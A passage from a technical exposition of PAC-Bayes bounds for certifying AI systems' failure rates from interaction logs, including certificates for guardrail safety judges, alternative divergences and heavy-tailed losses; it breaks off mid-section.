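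$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\,\big[\ln q-\ln p\big]+(1-q)\,\big[\ln(1-q)-\ln(1-p)\big].$$

This is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart. Write $r(\rho)$ and $R(\rho)$ for the empirical and true rates averaged over the posterior $\rho$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(\rho)\,\|\,R(\rho)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

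The certificate is the largest $R(\rho)$ that satisfies the inequality, which a computer finds in a moment by trial and error.

The proof has five steps.

1. **Control the error of one candidate.** Fix a candidate $\theta$ with true rate $R$. If its losses are independent and each is 0 or 1, its number of failures follows a binomial distribution. Averaging $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)}$ over that distribution makes every factor of $R$ cancel, leaving
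$$\mathbb E\,e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)}=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom nk\Big(\frac kn\Big)^k\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)^{n-k}\le 2\sqrt n .$$
**This step uses both independence and boundedness.** Losses anywhere between 0 and 1 also work, because replacing each by a coin toss with the same mean can only increase the left side. A loss with no upper limit has no such replacement.
2. **Average over the prior.** Every candidate satisfies the same inequality, so their average under $\pi$ does too. This step is why the operator has to fix $\pi$ before seeing the log.
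3. **Turn an average into a probability.** By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the prior average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)}$ is at most $2\sqrt n/\delta$.
4. **Switch from prior to posterior.** For any function $f$ of the candidates, the average of $f$ under $\rho$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under $\pi$. Take $f=n\,\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)$. The event in step 3 doesn't involve $\rho$, so the operator can choose $\rho$ after seeing everything. Other divergences can replace KL here, with a different version of step 1.
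5. **Bring the averages inside.** Because kl is convex, the kl between two averages is at most the average kl. Dividing by $n$ gives the bound.

For the example log, $2\sqrt n/\delta$ is 40,000 and its logarithm is 10.6. If the posterior equals the prior, the bound is 32.3 per million, nearly double the Clopper–Pearson figure for the same data.

Most of the difference comes from the factor $2\sqrt n$, which allows for posteriors spread over many candidates. Eamaz and Soltanalian give a version for a posterior concentrated on one candidate, where $\ln(1/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$. When the divergence term is zero, this version gives 19.9 per million. The remaining gap to 17.0 comes from using an exponential inequality instead of the exact binomial sum.

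The kl form matters far more for rare failures than for common ones. Alquier's simplest bound, derived from Hoeffding's inequality, adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the empirical rate of a system fixed in advance. On the example log, this gives 1,234 per million, about 60 times the 19.9 that kl gives with the same confidence term. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that losses lie between 0 and 1, so it allows for the variance of a system that fails half the time.

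### Certifying a safety judge by compressing it

The most developed use of this bound in AI oversight is to certify the judges themselves. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify guardrail models, which label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe so that a company can block the unsafe ones. They used five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard. They trained adapters for each model on four labelled datasets and computed the certificates from the same data.

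The length of the adapter's file bounds the divergence. Suppose a prior gives each possible adapter a weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of its file in bits. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no file is the beginning of another. A posterior that puts all its probability on one adapter then has a KL divergence of at most $L\ln 2$ from the prior, or about 0.69 per bit. The underlying guardrail model adds nothing to the divergence, however large it is, because it was fixed before the data were seen.

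Standard adapters are far too long to certify with a bound based on length alone. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, the largest dataset. BeaverTails has 300,567 cases, each with a yes-or-no label, so an adapter of that size has room to store every label, and such a bound cannot show whether it has learned anything.

Lamb and colleagues therefore developed LoRA-GT, which builds on an existing method that trains as little as one number for each layer of the network. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which has 32 layers, the smallest adapter consists of 32 numbers, each rounded to −1, 0 or 1, and a single scale that multiplies them all. The numbers take 64 bits and the scale takes 16, or 80 in total. The earlier method stored a separate scale for each layer and needed 576 bits.

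The ranges below cover the five models, with error meaning the share of cases that a judge mislabelled.

| Dataset | Cases used | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified error, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
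| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The certified error for standard LoRA was 100% in every row. LoRA-GT had the lowest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss. The second of the two losses is a score for the judge's stated probabilities. Certificates correlated much more closely with the length of the adapter than with the size of the model. Rounding to 2 bits gave the best average results on the two small datasets. Rounding to 4 bits did better on the two large ones, because the extra bits added little to the certificate there and rounding errors mattered more.

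Certificates within a percentage point or two of the test error are an achievement for a method that holds out no data for testing. But the judges with these tight certificates are the less accurate ones. On BeaverTails' 33,396 separate test cases, the largest Qwen3Guard with standard LoRA had an error rate of 14.1%. A simple bound from those cases alone certifies an error rate of at most about 14.6%, even after allowing for the choice among six LoRA settings, while the LoRA-GT certificate for the same model is 16.9%.

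Lamb and colleagues make a similar comparison by holding back part of the training data. Their compression method gave tighter bounds when they held back very little, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bounds became the tighter ones when they held back about 10% of the data on the two small datasets and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other. So compression helps most when labels are scarce.

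The certificates also assume that cases are i.i.d. and that the generator, the system whose output the judge labels, stays fixed. Its weights, sampling settings, system prompt and the mix of prompts it receives must all stay the same. The responses in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, so the 16.9% applies to judging Alpaca-7B on that dataset's prompts. A company that updates its model has to label new data and compute the certificate again.

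In this work, "tight" describes error rates of tens of percent. A judge with a 16.9% error rate would mislabel 169,000 interactions in a log of a million that contains ten failures.

The same technique loosens the bound much more, relative to the failure rate, when failures are rare. Suppose the company trains an 80-bit adapter on the example log, and the adapted system fails ten times on that log. Encoding the length of the description adds 11 bits, so the divergence is 91 × 0.693, or 63.1. Adding 10.6 for confidence gives 73.7, and solving the kl inequality gives a bound of 107 per million. Storing the random seed and the choice of settings would raise the bound slightly. The 576-bit version would give 469 per million.

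On BeaverTails, where the observed error is 16%, the penalty for an 80-bit adapter and the confidence term together add only 0.8 percentage points to the bound. On the example log, they raise the bound to more than ten times the observed failure rate, and each bit adds about 0.8 failures per million.

A company with this much labelled data would do better to split it. If it trains on half of the log and the adapted system fails five times in the other 500,000 interactions, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is 21 per million, regardless of the adapter's length.

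## The price of choosing a model with the same log: KL and generalised divergences

Splitting the log between choosing the model and certifying it removes the need to correct the bound for selection, but leaves only half the failures for certification. A company that has already used every interaction to choose its system can't do this. Its bound has to hold for whichever system it chose, and how much looser that makes the bound depends on the divergence used and on how much the company can assume about extreme errors.

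### Change of measure

A candidate's gap is the difference between its empirical and true failure rates. An operator can bound the average gap under the prior, but the certificate concerns the posterior. Change of measure, the fourth step of the PAC-Bayes-kl proof, turns a bound under the prior into a bound under every posterior.

Suppose a company has 100 system prompts with equal prior weights, and the average gap across them is 3 per million. The prompt it picks could still have a gap of 300 per million if the other 99 have none. If the company instead knows that the average squared gap is 9, no single gap can exceed $\sqrt{100 \times 9} = 30$ per million. This limit is tighter because squaring gives large gaps more weight in the average.

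Exponentials restrict the worst case further. If the average of $e^{h}$ over the 100 prompts is at most $C$, no single $e^h$ exceeds $100C$, so no single $h$ exceeds $\ln C + \ln 100$. Selection now adds 4.6 to the limit instead of multiplying it by 10 or 100. The general version, for any function $h$ of the candidates, is the inequality from that proof:

$$\mathbb E_{\rho}[h]\le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[e^{h}\big].$$

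Alquier proves that the two sides of the inequality are equal when the posterior weights each candidate in proportion to its prior weight times $e^{h}$, so no tighter inequality holds for all posteriors.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the probability argument applies only to the prior average of $e^h$. Change of measure therefore replaces the older union bound, which adds up the error probabilities of all the candidates, and it also works with infinitely many candidates.

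### A family of divergences

Squares, exponentials and other powers each lead to a different measure of how far the posterior has moved. Most of these belong to one family. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and let $d\rho/d\pi$ be the ratio of posterior to prior weight. The f-divergence is

$$D_f(\rho,\pi)=\int f\!\left(\frac{d\rho}{d\pi}\right)d\pi ,$$

and it is infinite if the posterior puts weight where the prior has none. Choosing $f(x)=x\ln x$ gives KL. Choosing $f(x)=x^2-1$ gives the chi-square divergence, $\chi^2(\rho,\pi)$, which is the prior average of the squared ratio, minus 1.

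The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$ takes a logarithm of a similar average:

$$D_\alpha(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\int\left(\frac{d\rho}{d\pi}\right)^{\alpha}d\pi .$$

It increases with $\alpha$, or at least never falls, and it approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. At order 2 it equals $\ln(1+\chi^2)$.

| Prior and posterior | KL | Chi-square | Rényi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior equal to the prior | 0 | 0 | 0 |
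| Two models at 50% each; posterior 90% on one | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Two models at 50% each; posterior all on one | 0.69 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Posterior all on a model with 1% prior weight | 4.6 | 99 | 4.6 |

If the company fixed one model before the log began, the prior and the posterior both put all their mass on that model, so every divergence is zero. The divergence term in a KL bound then vanishes, and the factor $1+\chi^2$ in a chi-square bound equals 1. Both reduce to ordinary confidence bounds, an exponential (Chernoff) bound for KL and Chebyshev's inequality for chi-square. PAC-Bayes adds nothing here, and the Clopper–Pearson bound of 17 per million is tighter than either.

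### A theorem that needs only moments

The KL inequality is useless when the prior average of $e^h$ has infinite expectation, as it can with heavy tails. Alquier and Guedj use powers instead. Fix $p>1$ and let $q=p/(p-1)$, so that $1/p+1/q=1$. Write $\Delta(\theta)=|r(\theta)-R(\theta)|$ for the size of candidate $\theta$'s gap, and define the moment term

$$M_q=\int \mathbb E\big[\Delta(\theta)^q\big]\,\pi(d\theta).$$

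Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior at once,

$$\left|\int R\,d\rho-\int r\,d\rho\right|\le\left(\frac{M_q}{\delta}\right)^{1/q}\left(\int\Big(\frac{d\rho}{d\pi}\Big)^p d\pi\right)^{1/p}.$$

The last integral is one plus the f-divergence with $f(x)=x^p-1$. The proof takes four lines. It starts by moving the absolute value inside the average:

$$\left|\int R\,d\rho-\int r\,d\rho\right|\le\int\Delta\,d\rho .$$

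This stops candidates that looked better than they are from offsetting candidates that looked worse. Nothing is lost if the posterior puts all its mass on one candidate, because there are no other candidates to offset it.

Next comes the change of measure itself, which is exact:

$$\int\Delta\,d\rho=\int\Delta\,\frac{d\rho}{d\pi}\,d\pi .$$

Hölder's inequality then separates the gaps from the weights:

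$$\int\Delta\,\frac{d\rho}{d\pi}\,d\pi\le\left(\int\Delta^q\,d\pi\right)^{1/q}\left(\int\Big(\frac{d\rho}{d\pi}\Big)^p d\pi\right)^{1/p}.$$

The two sides are equal only if the posterior gives more weight to candidates with larger gaps. For one prompt picked from 100, equality requires the chosen prompt to have the entire error and the other 99 to have none, which rarely happens in practice.

Markov's inequality deals with the remaining random quantity. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

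$$\int\Delta^q\,d\pi\le\frac1\delta\,\mathbb E\int\Delta^q\,d\pi=\frac{M_q}{\delta}.$$

At 95% confidence, Markov's inequality bounds the average by 20 times its expected value. It uses only the average's mean, so it ignores how unlikely such a large value usually is. As in the PAC-Bayes-kl proof, the operator can choose the posterior afterwards.

None of the four lines requires independence, bounded losses, finite exponential moments or identically distributed interactions. The difficulties of a real log, such as dependence and heavy tails, all enter the bound through $M_q$, which must be finite and which the operator has to bound by some other argument. The theorem defines $R$ as the expected value of the log's average, so it doesn't certify next month's rate unless conditions stay the same.

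With $p=q=2$ and independent interactions, $M_2$ is $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance of a single loss averaged over the prior. The theorem becomes

$$\int R\,d\rho\le\int r\,d\rho+\sqrt{\frac{s^2\,\big(1+\chi^2(\rho,\pi)\big)}{n\,\delta}} .$$

### Choosing one of K candidates

Suppose the company tries $K$ prompts with equal prior weights and deploys one of them. The KL divergence is then $\ln K$, which is added inside the bound. The chi-square divergence satisfies $1+\chi^2=K$, which multiplies the whole error term by $\sqrt K$.

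If $K=100$ and the chosen prompt failed 10 times in the million interactions of the example log, the PAC-Bayes-kl confidence term rises by 4.6, from 10.6 to 15.2, and the bound is 38.7 per million. For the chi-square bound, the operator also needs $s^2$. If every prompt's true failure rate is 10 per million, $s^2$ is 0.00001 and the typical gap is 3.2 per million. Hölder's inequality multiplies this gap by 10 and Markov's by $\sqrt{20}$, giving 141 per million. Adding the observed rate of 10 per million gives a bound of 151 per million.

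The table compares them with the union bound, which here means a Clopper–Pearson bound with error probability $\delta/K$ for each prompt. All figures are failures per million.

| Method | One model, δ = 0.05 | 100 candidates, δ = 0.05 | One model, δ = 0.001 | 100 candidates, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson with δ/K | 17.0 | 25.3 | 24.1 | 31.2 |
| PAC-Bayes-kl | 32.3 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 43.9 |
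| Chi-square, $s^2$ = 0.00001 | 24.1 | 151 | 110 | 1,010 |

For a short list of prompts and independent yes-or-no failures, the union bound is the best of the three and the easiest to explain. PAC-Bayes becomes worthwhile when the list is very long or infinite, or when the company deploys a mixture. The chi-square bound is for logs where the other two are invalid.

Chi-square also does badly at high confidence. Its error term contains $1/\sqrt\delta$, so moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies that term by $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. The KL bound contains $\ln(1/\delta)$, which only rises from 3.0 to 6.9. At 99.9% confidence, where one certificate in a thousand may be wrong, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 5 per million higher than at 95%, and the chi-square bound is 859 per million higher.

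Selecting among $K$ candidates adds the factor $\sqrt K$ to the error term when only the variance of the plain average is known. The factor isn't just the result of a loose step in the proof, because applying Chebyshev's inequality to each candidate with error probability $\delta/K$ gives exactly the same error term, provided all the variances are equal.

The chi-square penalty is prohibitive for large families. For the 80-bit adapter considered earlier, whose full description takes 91 bits, it would multiply the error term by $2^{45.5}$, about 50 trillion.

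The bound is somewhat tighter for continuous families if many neighbouring candidates perform almost equally well. Alquier and Guedj assume that the prior gives weight at least $\gamma^d$ to candidates within $\gamma$ of the best empirical rate, where $d$ is often the number of adjustable parameters. The best posterior's bound is then at most $2(M_q/\delta)^{1/(q+d)}$ above that rate. With $q=2$ and the same variance as before, this maximum gap is 1,170 per million for a single alert threshold ($d=1$) and 31% for ten parameters. Halving the gap takes 8 times as much data for the single threshold and 4,096 times as much for ten parameters.

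#### Where the variance comes from

The value of 0.00001 for $s^2$ was an assumption about true failure rates, which the certificate is supposed to bound. It is also an average over every candidate, including those the company would never deploy. If one of the 100 prompts is broken and fails 1% of the time, the average variance rises to about 0.00011, and the bound for the good prompt rises from 151 to 477 per million. Neither of the other two methods has this problem.

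For yes-or-no failures, the operator can drop the assumption. A candidate's variance is at most its true failure rate, so $s^2$ is at most the true rate averaged over the prior. The theorem also bounds that average, because it holds for every posterior, including one equal to the prior. If the 100 prompts averaged 10 failures per million on the log, the average true rate $x$, in failures per million, satisfies $x\le10+\sqrt{20x}$, so $x$ is at most 37.3. Using 0.0000373 for $s^2$ raises the bound for the chosen prompt to 283 per million. This adds no error probability, because both bounds hold on the same event. The argument does not work for costs with no upper limit.

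### Higher moments bring back the logarithm

With a general power $q$, selection multiplies the error term by $K^{1/q}$ and confidence multiplies it by $(1/\delta)^{1/q}$. Both shrink as $q$ grows, while the moment itself gets bigger. Alquier and Guedj work out the balance for sub-Gaussian losses, whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If $\sigma^2$ is the sub-Gaussian parameter, the error term for the candidate with the lowest empirical rate is

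$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac qn}\left(\frac{2K}{\delta}\right)^{1/q},$$

and setting $q=2\ln(2K/\delta)$ turns it into

$$\sqrt{\frac{2e\,\sigma^2\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The penalty for selection is again logarithmic. For $K=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the multiplier on $\sigma/\sqrt n$ falls from 89 at $q=2$ to 16 at $q=4$ and 6.7 at $q=16$, which is close to the power that minimises it.

That formula works poorly for rare failures because it uses $\sigma=1/2$, which covers every loss between 0 and 1, and so gives an error term of about 3,400 per million. Using the actual moments of a failure count makes the error term much smaller. If each candidate's count has a mean of 10 and is close to a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for rare independent events, its central moments are 10 for $q=2$, 310 for $q=4$, 17,510 for $q=6$ and about 1.55 million for $q=8$.

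| Power $q$ | Bound with 100 candidates, per million |
|---|---|
| 2 | 151 |
| 4 | 38.1 |
| 6 | 28.1 |
| 8 | 25.4 |

These figures rely on the same circular assumption about true rates as the 151, so nobody should publish them as certificates. They do show that much of the $\sqrt K$ penalty comes from stopping at the second moment, since going to the fourth removes 80% of the excess over the empirical rate. An operator can do that only if the losses have a finite fourth moment. A loss whose tail probability shrinks like $t^{-3}$ has a finite variance but no finite fourth moment, and Alquier and Guedj recommend keeping $q$ at 2 or below for data that may be heavy-tailed.

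### The posterior that minimises the bound

An operator free to choose any posterior can choose the one with the lowest bound. For the simplest KL bound, Alquier shows that this is the Gibbs posterior, which weights each candidate by

$$\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda r(\theta)} .$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the posterior favours candidates with low empirical failure rates. The operator must set it without looking at the log. Every candidate with nonzero prior weight keeps nonzero posterior weight.

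The minimiser of Alquier and Guedj's bound has a cut-off. Let $u$ be the smallest number that satisfies

$$\int\big[u-r(\theta)\big]_+^{\,q}\,\pi(d\theta)=\frac{M_q}{\delta},$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The best posterior weights each candidate in proportion to

$$\pi(\theta)\,\big[u-r(\theta)\big]_+^{1/(p-1)},$$

and $u$ is the value of the bound. Any candidate whose empirical rate is above $u$ gets no weight. (The worked time-series example in their paper leaves out the power $q$, which should be a square there.)

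Suppose 50 of the 100 prompts failed 10 times per million and the other 50 failed 30 times, and take $s^2=0.00002$ to match. In units of failures per million, $M_2/\delta$ is 400, so $u$ solves

$$\tfrac12(u-10)^2+\tfrac12(u-30)^2=400,$$

which gives $u=37.3$. The posterior puts 79% of its weight on the better group, spread evenly, and 21% on the worse one. An even spread over the better group alone has a bound of 38.3, hardly any different, but a single prompt from that group has a bound of 210.

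The mixture's bound is much lower because the company has narrowed down the prompts much less. To use it, the company would draw a prompt at random for each conversation, and the certificate would cover the resulting average failure rate. If it drew one prompt and kept it, the certificate would cover the average over possible draws but not that prompt's own failure rate. Most companies want to deploy one prompt, which the lower bound wouldn't certify.

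### Which step loses the most

The idea of replacing KL in this way came from Bégin, Germain and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence*, who were working with independent examples and yes-or-no errors. They broke the standard PAC-Bayes proof into four inequalities and swapped the KL change of measure for one based on Hölder's inequality and the Rényi divergence. At order 2 their result is the chi-square bound with the variance set to its maximum of 1/4:

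$$\int R\,d\rho\le\int r\,d\rho+\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2(\rho,\pi)+1}{4n\delta}} .$$

On the example log, this gives 0.22% for one fixed model and 2.2% for one chosen from 100. Alquier and Guedj noticed that the same argument still holds without bounded losses or independence if a general moment replaces the 1/4.

Bégin and colleagues also measured how much slack each inequality introduces, which requires knowing the true error rates. They therefore drew training sets with replacement from a dataset of 8,124 mushroom descriptions and treated the full dataset as the true distribution. The candidates were 440 one-question classifiers in one experiment, 500 shallow decision trees in another, and 500 deeper trees in a third. The prior was uniform, and the posterior weights were set by the AdaBoost algorithm.

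The Rényi bounds were slightly tighter than the KL ones. With weak classifiers, the Rényi change of measure was much tighter than the KL one, but applying Markov's inequality then removed most of the advantage. These results used order 1.1, which corresponds to a very high moment, $q=11$. The researchers left the chi-square bound out of their plots because it was significantly looser. The experiment therefore supports using other divergences when high moments exist, but not when only the variance is available.

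### Newer change-of-measure inequalities

Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, derived inequalities for several f-divergences from a formula that expresses each divergence as a maximum over functions. Work from 2025 and 2026 gets similar or better results from a simpler principle, the data processing inequality. Applying the same processing step to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart, so no f-divergence between them can grow.

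Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, apply this to a step that reduces everything to one yes-or-no fact, whether a candidate's own confidence bound has failed. Let $Q(E)$ be the probability of failure when the candidate comes from the prior, independently of the log, and $P(E)$ the probability when the log determines the choice. For chi-square they get

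$$P(E)\le\sqrt{Q(E)\,(1+\chi^2)} .$$

With 100 equally weighted candidates, keeping $P(E)$ at 5% requires each candidate's bound to fail with probability at most $0.05^2/100$, or 1 in 40,000. The union bound requires only 1 in 2,000. Under an exponential bound such as kl, the stricter requirement loosens the bound only slightly, because the failure probability enters through its logarithm. On the example log, the chi-square version gives 32.3 per million, against 38.7 for PAC-Bayes-kl and 151 for the variance-based chi-square bound. The $\sqrt K$ penalty therefore comes from the weak tail assumption, not from chi-square itself.

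The Rényi bound from Guan and colleagues becomes the Occam's razor bound, which is the union bound in kl form, as the Rényi order goes to infinity. This removes the $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and gives 27.8 per million. In a simulation with 50 classifiers and between 100 and 1,600 examples, the Rényi version was the tightest of their bounds. But the Occam's razor bound dates from the 1980s and is already known to be the best possible for this problem without further information.

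The new bound also bases every candidate's penalty on the smallest prior weight on the list. Suppose a company gives its current prompt 99% of the prior and splits the rest equally among 99 alternatives. The penalty for keeping the current prompt is 0.01 under the Occam's razor bound, but under the new bound it is 9.2 whichever prompt is chosen. The new bound also requires independent interactions, losses between 0 and 1 and, as stated, a finite list.

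Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, show that this reduction to a yes-or-no event gives the best possible inequality for any f-divergence when only the event's probabilities matter. They improve on earlier results for the squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon divergences and several others. For KL and chi-square, the two that matter most here, their inequalities equal the best already known. Their chi-square form is

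$$P(E)\le Q(E)+\sqrt{Q(E)\,(1-Q(E))\,\chi^2},$$

which is slightly tighter than the one Guan and colleagues use. With 100 candidates and $Q(E)$ at 1 in 2,000, it gives 22.3% instead of 22.4%.

Liu and colleagues extend their PAC-Bayes result to sub-Gaussian losses, which can be unbounded but not heavy-tailed. The result also measures divergence from the algorithm's average output over all the logs it might have received. An operator with only one log can't compute that distribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the practical implications of their bounds aren't yet clear.

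*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) applies the data processing inequality more practically, to neural networks whose weights can be rescaled without changing what the network computes. Merging settings that behave identically can only reduce an f-divergence. If a company's 100 adapters fall into 20 equal groups of identical adapters, the effective $K$ is 20, and the chi-square bound drops from 151 to 73 per million. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound drops only from 38.7 to 36.6. The adapters in a group must behave identically on every possible input, not just on those in the log.

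Of the recent papers, only *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond sub-Gaussian losses. It assumes sub-Weibull tails, meaning that the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-(t/c)^{\theta}}$ for some constant $c$. When $\theta$ is below 1, exponential moments can be infinite and KL arguments fail. The paper replaces KL with the $f$-divergence given by $f(x)=x\,\ln^{1/\theta}(x+A)$, where $A$ is a constant, and bounds this divergence in terms of Rényi divergence.

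Under this assumption, the expected size of the largest of $K$ errors grows like $(\ln K)^{1/\theta}$. For $\theta=1/2$, going from 100 candidates to a million multiplies this by 9, while $\sqrt K$ grows by a factor of 100. So losses can have fairly heavy tails and still avoid most of the $\sqrt K$ growth. These bounds apply to expected error, so a certificate needs a further step to attach a confidence level. The assumption is also much stronger than finite variance, because a sub-Weibull loss has finite moments of every order. For every $\theta$, it excludes losses whose tails shrink like a power of $t$, including the audit weights with tail $t^{-2}$.

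## Heavy-tailed losses

Assume again that interactions are independent, so heavy tails are the only difficulty. The losses are now costs or severities with no upper limit. The chi-square bound applies if their variance is finite, but it carries the $\sqrt K$ penalty for selection. An operator who needs only an upper bound on a non-negative loss can avoid that penalty without further assumptions, but must still assume something about the tail.

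### A catastrophe missing from the log

If every interaction with the company's model carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, that risk adds $1,000 to the average cost of an interaction. Yet a log of a million interactions will contain no catastrophe 99.9% of the time. In those cases, an otherwise identical system without this risk produces the same logs. A certified upper bound on the average cost that is correct 95% of the time for the dangerous system must therefore exceed $1,000 at least 94.9% of the time for the safe one.

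The catastrophe can be any size, so the same argument works for a million dollars per interaction or any other figure. Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved the general result in 1956. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a short proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). They pick any target value above the true mean and mix in a huge loss with a probability $\epsilon$ just large enough to raise the mean to that target. This changes the probability of any event in a log of $n$ interactions by at most $n\epsilon$, and they can make $\epsilon$ arbitrarily small by making the loss larger. So an upper bound valid for every non-negative loss with a finite mean must be infinite at least 95% of the time. This is true however long the log is, because the catastrophe can always be made rarer.

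An assumption about a moment removes the problem. Write $m_p=\mathbb E[\ell^p]$ for the $p$-th moment of the loss. An event that costs $M$ with probability $q$ adds $qM^p$ to this moment and $qM$ to the average, so

$$qM\le m_p^{1/p}\,q^{(p-1)/p}.$$

For $p>1$, the right side shrinks as the event gets rarer, so an event too rare to appear in the log can't add much to the average. The right side doesn't shrink for $p=1$, and *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) likewise notes that a finite first moment alone doesn't guarantee a polynomial rate of improvement as $n$ grows.

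The company can't use its log to check a moment assumption, because a catastrophe too rare to appear in the log can still affect the moment. Failure counts avoid this problem because every moment of a loss that is either 0 or 1 is finite.

### Which way the average goes wrong

If a loss has variance $\sigma^2$, Chebyshev's inequality puts the average of $n$ losses within $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$ of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. Olivier Catoni showed in 2012 that this polynomial dependence on $\delta$ is essentially the best possible for the ordinary average.

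Suppose, for example, that a loss is usually zero but equals $\sigma\sqrt{n/\delta}$ with probability $\delta/n$. Its variance is almost exactly $\sigma^2$. The large value appears in about a fraction $\delta$ of logs of length $n$, and when it appears, it raises the average by $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), this is 4.5 times $\sigma/\sqrt n$, compared with 2.4 times for the usual exponential bound on normally distributed losses.

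But in this example the average is far too high, and a certificate fails only when the average is too low. In the other 95% of logs, which lack the large loss, the average falls short of the true mean by only $0.22\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. More generally, no single non-negative loss can lower the average by more than $R/n$, where $R$ is the true mean. A certificate is therefore wrong only when many interactions have unusually low losses, although one extreme interaction can make it too high to be useful.

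### A KL bound from the second moment

The asymmetry leads to a better bound through one inequality. For every $x\ge0$,

$$e^{-x}\le 1-x+\frac{x^2}{2}.$$

Set $x=\lambda\ell$ for some $\lambda>0$ and take expectations. Because $1+y\le e^y$ for any $y$,

$$\mathbb E\,e^{-\lambda\ell}\le 1-\lambda R+\frac{\lambda^2m_2}{2}\le \exp\!\Big(-\lambda R+\frac{\lambda^2m_2}{2}\Big).$$

The exponent on the left is negative, so the expectation is finite however heavy the tail. Multiplying over $n$ independent interactions gives

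$$\mathbb E\exp\!\Big(n\lambda(R-r)-\frac{n\lambda^2m_2}{2}\Big)\le 1 .$$

This replaces the first step of the PAC-Bayes-kl proof. Averaging over the prior, Markov's inequality and the KL change of measure then work as before. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior at once,

$$R(\rho)\le r(\rho)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,m_2(\rho)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n\lambda},$$

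where $m_2(\rho)$ is the second moment averaged over the posterior. The operator must fix $\lambda$ before seeing the log. For a single model chosen in advance, the best value of $\lambda$ makes the margin above the observed average $\sqrt{2m_2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$.

For yes-or-no failures, $\ell^2=\ell$, so the second moment equals the failure rate and the operator doesn't have to assume anything about it. Setting $\lambda=1/2$ and rearranging gives

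$$R(\rho)\le\frac43\,r(\rho)+\frac83\cdot\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

On the example log, with no selection, this bound is 13.3 + 8.0 = 21.3 per million, compared with 17.0 per million for Clopper–Pearson. Choosing one of 100 equally weighted candidates raises this bound to 33.6 per million and the chi-square bound to 151 per million.

Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *PAC-Bayes with Unbounded Losses through Supermartingales*, had already obtained a KL bound for non-negative losses with a finite second moment. Writing $\hat m_2(\rho)$ for the average squared loss in the log, their result for i.i.d. data is

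$$R(\rho)\le r(\rho)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big[\hat m_2(\rho)+m_2(\rho)\big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2/\delta)}{n\lambda}.$$

This bound is slightly looser than the one above, but it holds for all log lengths simultaneously. The proof uses a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. The certificate therefore stays valid if the operator recomputes it every day, unlike a Clopper–Pearson bound. The simpler bound also has this property, since the exponential in its derivation is a supermartingale.

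In both cases $\lambda$ has to stay fixed, so the term with $m_2$ never shrinks, and each choice of $\lambda$ suits only logs of a certain length. With $\lambda=1/2$, for example, the simpler certificate for a failure rate is always at least a third above the observed rate.

### When the variance is infinite

The same method works with less than a second moment. For $1<p\le2$ and $x\ge0$,

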